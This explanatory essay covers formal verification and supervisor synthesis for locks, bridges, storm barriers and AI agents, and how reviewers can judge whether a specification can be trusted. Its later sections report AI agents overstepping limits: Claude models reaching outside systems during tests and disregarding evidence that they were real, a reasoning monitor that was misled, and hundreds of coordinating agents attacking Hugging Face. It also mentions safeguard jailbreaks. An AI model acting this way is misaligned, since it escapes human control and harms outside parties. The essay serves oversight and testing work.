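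In *Supervisory Control Synthesis for a Waterway Lock*, Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues modelled a lock at Tilburg as a set of small state machines, which together had 6.0 × 10³² states. From this model and 234 requirements, a laptop took a few seconds to compute a supervisor that reduced the number of states to 6.0 × 10²⁴. Another program turned the supervisor into 12,000 lines of PLC code, which the team ran on an experimental set-up.

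One requirement is that a gate may open only if the water is level on both sides of it and everything at the other end is closed. For each gate at the other end, the formula checks that the sensor reads "closed" and that the motor is not opening the gate. The motor check is needed because the sensor can still read "closed" for a moment after a gate begins to open.

It is easy to make small mistakes in such formulas. The lights for incoming ships must be red before a gate closes, and the formula should test both the command sent to each light and the lamps themselves. In the published formula, one of the four terms tests a lamp where the pattern calls for a command. This may be only a misprint in the article, but synthesis would enforce a mistaken requirement as strictly as a correct one.

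The Algera complex near Rotterdam combines a lock with a drawbridge. Reijnen and colleagues modelled its 80 actuators, 96 sensors and 63 operator commands. The model has 2.3 × 10⁵⁷ states and 491 requirements. Most of the additional rules protect road traffic. Warning signs light up 15 seconds before the stop signs. The entry barriers then close before the exit barriers, so that no car is trapped on the bridge.

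Engineers have since applied the method to real installations. Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues report in *Synthesis-Based Engineering of Supervisory Controllers* that a Rijkswaterstaat bridge with generated PLC code passed its regular site acceptance test, the check an owner makes before taking over an installation. They also describe a computed supervisor that controlled a rotating bridge over the Wilhelmina Canal and was designed to keep working, with reduced service, after a sensor or actuator failed. For locks, engineers can now choose features such as the number of gate sets from a menu, and a program assembles the model.

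Synthesis can also test a handwritten controller. Fokkink and colleagues applied it to the moving parts of an industrial metal printer, with six rules against collisions and other damage. The algorithm adds nothing if the existing program already obeys the rules. It added conditions for at least two of them, which revealed the faults and supplied the corrections.

By March 2025, Rijkswaterstaat was ready to make the method standard for renovating movable bridges and locks, according to IO+'s *Synthesis-Based Engineering for bridge and lock renovations* (2025). The agency will use it to work out the control requirements before inviting bids. Contractors will still write the software, so the guarantee from synthesis does not automatically cover the program that moves the bridge. Somebody has to check that program against the model, or the contractor has to generate the code from the model.

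### How far synthesis scales

Computation is no longer the main obstacle for a lock. Hendriks and colleagues compared two versions of the synthesis software on 23 models. The newer version, from 2024, needed 274 times fewer operations on average, but a few very large reductions account for most of that average, and the median reduction was a factor of 5.4. Synthesis for the Tilburg lock now takes 0.73 seconds.

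The hardest of the 23 models was of a machine that prints circuits on silicon wafers. The machine's supervisor must track the order in which wafers pass through.

| Production wafers in the machine | Time to compute the supervisor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 10 minutes |
| 3 | More than 8 hours |
| 4 | No result after 100 hours, or out of memory |

The real machine holds seven wafers. The researchers got these times with settings they had tuned for this model, and with the standard settings even the one-wafer case took 97 seconds. An engineer would have to split the problem among several smaller supervisors. For the Tilburg lock, splitting it reduced the number of states from 6.0 × 10²⁴ with a single supervisor to 2.9 × 10¹⁰.

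### Who can maintain a formal specification?

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam from storm surges with two floating doors, each 210 m long. Its computer closes them automatically, because a design analysis found that human decisions in a crisis would make the barrier less reliable. The system is rated SIL 4. The barrier closes once a year for a test and otherwise only in rare storms, so ordinary use reveals few faults.

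In the 1990s, its designers specified the software in two formal languages, Z for the functions and data and Promela for the order of events. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues report in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods* that the software still works as intended, but that few people in industry can still read the specifications. The researchers doubt that a software company could reuse the specifications for a renovation.

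They therefore modelled part of the system again for supervisor synthesis, with 19 components and 95 requirements. The computation took a few seconds, but finding the requirements took long discussions. The original designers had not formalised the decision rules, and the documents listed steps in order without giving reasons. One step was to tell the harbour control centre about the closure before raising the water in the docks where the doors float. The team first wrote this as a rule that the water may rise only after the harbour has confirmed the message. The barrier's experts corrected the rule so that if no confirmation arrives in time, the system gives a warning and carries on. Under the first version, a broken connection to the harbour could have kept the barrier open in a storm.

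The new model may have the same problem in another 30 years, since engineers in industry rarely know automata theory either. Goorden and colleagues wrote every part of the model in plain text, mathematics and code, so that someone who can read only one of these can still check it.

### An attack on the stop itself

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them with malicious software that security researchers named TRITON. The attackers had first taken over a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers. Each controller had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but the staff had left the keys in the position that allowed it. The attack was discovered because the controllers detected a fault and shut down the plant.

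If the attack had worked, the plant could have run normally with a trip that no longer protected it. A failure rate of one in 777 demands does not apply in that case, because it describes parts that fail at random, and an attacker can disable the trip before driving the pressure up.

A plant's control and safety systems are often less separate than the standard's principle would imply. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes a range of designs. In the oldest, the two systems share nothing. In others, a data link connects them, or they share a network and an engineering workstation. In the most integrated designs, both run on the same computer. Manufacturers can get all of these designs certified under IEC 61508, but the Association notes that the risk from cyberattacks grows with integration.

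### Language models in plant control

Researchers have begun to use language models to control small processes. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a model proposes each action, and the system simulates it and checks the outcome against fixed rules. If the outcome breaks a rule, the model gets an explanation and another attempt. When the attempts run out, control passes to a cautious fallback program or a person.

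In the first test, GPT-4o and its smaller version had to find a path from a fault back to normal operation in 180 random state machines with up to 25 states. Both always found a valid path within five corrections. This is weak evidence for using a language model, since a breadth-first search finds the shortest path in such a graph almost instantly and uses only allowed transitions. In the second test, a model controlled two heaters on a laboratory kit about as well as a standard controller did. The recorded failures included ignored instructions and crude approximations of the physics. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may need fewer corrections.

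The simulation, the rule checks and the fallback are all part of the same control software as the model, so they do not replace a safety instrumented system. Under IEC 61511, a trip is adequately independent if neither a failure of the other functions nor access to their programming can cause it to fail dangerously. A design could let a language model read the safety system's measurements and still pass this test. It would fail if the model could log in to a workstation that also programs the safety controllers, which is the route the TRITON attackers took.

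The choice of controller matters even when the trip is fully separate. HSE expects designers to consider how often control system failures will require the trip to act. If an erratic controller pushes the pressure to its limit once a year instead of once in ten years, the same trip from the worked example can be expected to fail once in 777 years instead of once in 7,770.

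## Judging whether a specification can be trusted

When a specification comes with a machine-checked proof, a reviewer rarely needs to recheck the logic. But a system with a valid proof can still be unsafe if the model omits something, the code does not match the model, or staff have switched off the stop mechanism. These failures show different signs and need different tests.

| Failure | How it shows | Test |
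|---|---|---|
| A missing state variable | The same state and action lead to different results | Replay real logs through the model |
| A false assumption about the surroundings | An event occurs that the model rules out | Replay logs, and cause unlikely events on purpose |
| A property that holds vacuously | The proof still succeeds after someone breaks the design | Vacuity checks and deliberate faults |
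| Code that differs from the model | The system takes a step that the model forbids | Conformance tests |
| A path around the filter | An effect has no matching entry in the filter's log | Try every path to an effect |
| Too many stops | Staff reset without checking, or bypass the stop | Stop drills and a count of bypasses |
| A change after the proof | The running version is not the proved one | Compare the versions and rerun the proof |

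### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each coordinates several servers that hold copies of the same data. The study found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications.

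They found no bugs in the protocols that coordinate the servers, despite searching for more than eight months. Such protocols are notoriously difficult, and mature systems without proofs have many bugs in theirs. The proofs had therefore worked well for the parts they covered. The faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines of code, short enough for a reviewer to read closely. But the sample is small, and all three systems were research prototypes.

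### Missing variables and false assumptions

Chapar's design assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could keep a server from ever showing later updates, and a duplicate could overwrite a new value with an old one.

To test such assumptions, Fonseca and colleagues wrote a program that duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and returns unexpected errors, as a real operating system may do. This program and some targeted tests found 10 of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer. The remaining bug occurred when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and another then ran out of a type of memory while running code generated from the verified program. The proof did not cover memory use. A tester could check the warehouse cart's assumptions in a similar way by jamming the radio,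 wetting the floor and holding the door half shut.

To replay a log, an engineer translates each entry into a model state and checks that the specification allows every step from one entry to the next. If the cart's log goes from parked to moving without a start command, the replay fails at that step, and the engineer may discover that workers sometimes push the cart by hand.

A missing variable is harder to find, because the specification may allow every logged step. Baheri and Wei's Markov test can reveal some of these omissions. The reviewer can also go through past accidents and check whether the model would have distinguished each dangerous situation from a harmless one.

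Replay covers only what has happened. If 30,000 trips produce no mismatch, the true mismatch rate is below about one in 10,000 trips at 95% confidence, provided future trips resemble the logged ones. The log must also be detailed enough to catch short events, such as a door that closes and reopens within a second.

### Properties that hold for the wrong reason

The property "if the link is lost, the cart stops" holds *vacuously* in a model where the link can never be lost. The simplest check is to use the model checker to look for a run in which the link is lost. If there is none, the proof does not show that the cart would stop after losing the link. A more general check is to make each part of the property stricter in turn. If the property still holds, the original part did not affect whether the property held.

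One of Chapar's example programs contained an assertion that could never fail. In the example, a user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The program tested whether the post had appeared, but the assertion then checked the post again instead of the photo. Eriksson's method for explaining failed checks can help find such mistakes because it also explains successful ones. If a rule holds only because its condition never occurs, the explanation lists nothing except the absence of that condition.

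Another test is to break the design on purpose and see whether the proof fails. If an engineer removes the cart's guard on starting or its guard on closing the door, the checker should find a forbidden state within two steps. Deleting an event cannot make new states reachable, so it never violates a prohibition. Faults that test prohibitions must therefore add events or loosen guards. Removing the forced brake, for example, tests the requirement that the cart stops.

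Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that discards repeated requests. The proof still succeeded because the specification had never required each request to take effect only once. Without the disabled code, a client that resends a request after losing the reply could add to a counter twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider this requirement part of the property they had proved. The researchers still counted the omission as a bug because applications usually rely on requests taking effect only once. A reviewer should treat such a disagreement as a warning, since users may read the specification as the researchers did.

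Old bugs are good faults to introduce deliberately because they are known to be realistic. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents proved security properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol. When the researchers ran the same system on older versions with known flaws, the proofs failed, as they should have.

### Code that differs from the model

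A conformance test puts the real system into a state from the model, triggers an event and compares the result with the model. The cart with the door lock needs 36 tests, 30 for transitions that must be possible and six for those that the supervisor must block. The tester should also send commands at moments when the model does not provide for them, such as a reset while the cart is moving.

These tests are enough only if the code has no states that the model lacks. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it discarded the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk. A crash between the two steps lost data, and testing each transition once would never have reached that point. If the cart's code may have k more states than the model, standard test methods need up to about 8ᵏ times as many tests, because the model has eight events. Three extra states would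 raise the number from 36 to about 18,000.

The verification tool also needs testing. Two of the bugs in IronFleet's tools could make the tools accept incorrect programs. One came from incompatible software libraries, and the other occurred when a signal from the operating system interrupted the tool. A reviewer can run the tool on a program known to be wrong, using the same computer and settings, and confirm that the tool rejects it.

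### Paths around the filter

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) acknowledges that neither the company nor the partner that built the tests had noticed the error, and adds that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal it sooner.

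A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every path by which the agent could affect the outside world, including network routes, passwords and access tokens, scheduled jobs, other agents, and workstations like the one the TRITON attackers used. Someone should then try each path with the agent's own permissions and confirm that the filter controls it. The reviewer can also take effects recorded in the logs of outside services and look for the matching entries in the filter's log. If an effect has no matching entry, the list is missing a path.

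The second method matters because people tend to search where they already suspect a problem. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs in which the company believed a model could have had internet access. It missed a group of runs that also had access, and that group included the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity.

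In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the test set-up. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had disregarded evidence that the systems were real. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. A block on outside connections would have worked regardless of whether the model treated the environment as real.

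### Stop drills and bypasses

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a *stand-down drill*. An organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. The article recommends that organisations run the drill while the agents work as a team, and that the agents pass it before they receive access to real systems.

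Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during internal tests in July 2026. According to an investigation by the nonprofit METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI replied that these were research systems with reduced safeguards. But a drill that stops one agent at a time could not have tested whether such a group would stop, because the other agents can continue the stopped agent's work.

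A realistic drill begins without warning in the middle of a task, while payments are pending and agents have delegated work to each other. Staff should measure the result from the logs of outside services, because an agent's report that it has stopped may be wrong. Suppose 19 of 20 agents stop within five seconds, but the last has scheduled a job to run an hour later. A two-minute drill would miss that job, so staff must either run the drill for longer than the longest delay or search for scheduled work separately. They can also plant a dummy agent that ignores the stop order, to test whether the drill detects it.

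A few successful drills are weak evidence that the stop rarely fails. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 successes in a row under similar conditions.

The reviewer also needs records of stops, resets and bypasses, because drills do not reveal whether staff disable the stop on ordinary days. If the restart checklist takes two minutes and most resets happen within ten seconds, staff are skipping the checklist. Even short bypasses can cause more failures than faults in the equipment. The high-pressure trip in the earlier example fails about once in 777 demands. If staff bypass it for 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time, and dangerous pressures are just as likely during a bypass, it fails about once in 89 demands and drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

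### Changes after the proof

A proof applies to particular versions of the model, code and settings. The developer can record a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. The reviewer then computes the fingerprints of the running system's files and compares them with the recorded ones. If any differ, the developer has to identify the change and rerun the affected proofs and tests.

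The system's surroundings can also change while every file stays the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people driving more aggressively around driverless cars once they get used to them. A safety record from before that change may no longer apply. The system therefore has to monitor its assumptions during operation and switch to a fallback when one fails.

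### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of the most dangerous AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees before deployment. They argue that testing alone is not enough because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof or a limit on the probability of a violation. The paper grades specifications from 0 to 7. The cart's fire-door rule would be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties. A level 7 specification would capture everything people want in every situation.

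Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing tool Hypothesis, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because the developer now has to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time analysing specific threats. The talk criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so nobody can write the model that this proof would need.

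A cautious abstraction is a partial answer. A synthesis machine could check something narrower, such as whether any protein the sequence encodes could help a virus enter a human cell, and refuse to make the sequence unless the answer is clearly no. It would also refuse some useful gene therapies, and other kinds of harm would need separate checks.

For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a set of possible actions and that the proof hold for all of them. This is sound, but the resulting requirements can be hard to meet. The cart on the wet floor needs 9.6 m of clear space if people only walk, at 1.5 m/s. If they may run at 5 m/s, it needs about 21 m, which may be more than the warehouse has.

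They also propose including the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1%, this is only 37% after 1,000 steps. Reaching 99% would require an ε of about 0.001%, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure an error rate that small for a model of a city or an economy.

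They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to harm, while the verifier's model has to cover all of them. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, which is a good reason to write them down, though they can still be wrong.

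Harm is also hard to define, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Forbidding advice that the AI believes is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Developers can use a narrower substitute for "harm", but the guarantee then covers only the substitute.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that models with billions of parameters are far too large to verify. This objection applies less to filters, because they don't require analysing the network. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

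The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding an attempt to apply the idea. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a planned "gatekeeper" that would let an autonomous AI act only within limits agreed for a particular application. The programme set out to answer three objections: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that a provably safe AI could not compete economically, and that nobody would use one.

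The plan has changed considerably. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before choosing a team because, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the £59 million programme also dropped a planned call for applications that control physical systems. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as the programme's director.

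The programme's revised plan, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in 2027. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before.

None of these reasons is evidence that the world cannot be modelled. But the new plan starts with software, where the critics' objections are weakest because engineers can describe a program far more precisely than a city. An earlier US programme showed that verified software, including software on a helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by testers. The harder claims about physical systems will be tested less than ARIA first planned.

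Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds agree that the difficulty lies in the specification and its assumptions. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend increasingly on these, and people will have to audit them. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such an audit can succeed for the largest risks.

### Documents to ask for

Standards for railway and aviation software already require much of the following evidence, but a reviewer of an AI agent may have to request it. The assumptions and the list of paths are a good place to start, because the bugs in the verified systems and the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests were problems with one or both of these.

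- **Hazards:** each hazard, the formal condition that represents it, and the variables that the condition needs.
- **Model and properties:** files that a checker can run, a version in plain language, and a list of what the designers left out.
- **Assumptions:** the evidence for each one, who is responsible for it, and what the system does if it turns out to be false.
- **Proof:** the checker's output, the version and settings of the tool, and any limit on the number of steps or components it covered.
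- **Vacuity checks and deliberate faults:** all results, including the faults that the checker did not detect.
- **Log replay:** the period covered, and an explanation for every mismatch.
- **Conformance tests:** the states and events tested, with fingerprints of the tested version and the running one.
- **Paths to an effect:** the complete list, with the date and result of the latest attempt on each path.
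- **Stop drills:** the conditions, the longest measured stopping time, and any activity that continued afterwards.
- **Stops and bypasses:** how often each happened in the past year, for how long, and who approved it.
- **Changes:** everything that changed after the proof, and which proofs and tests the developer repeated.
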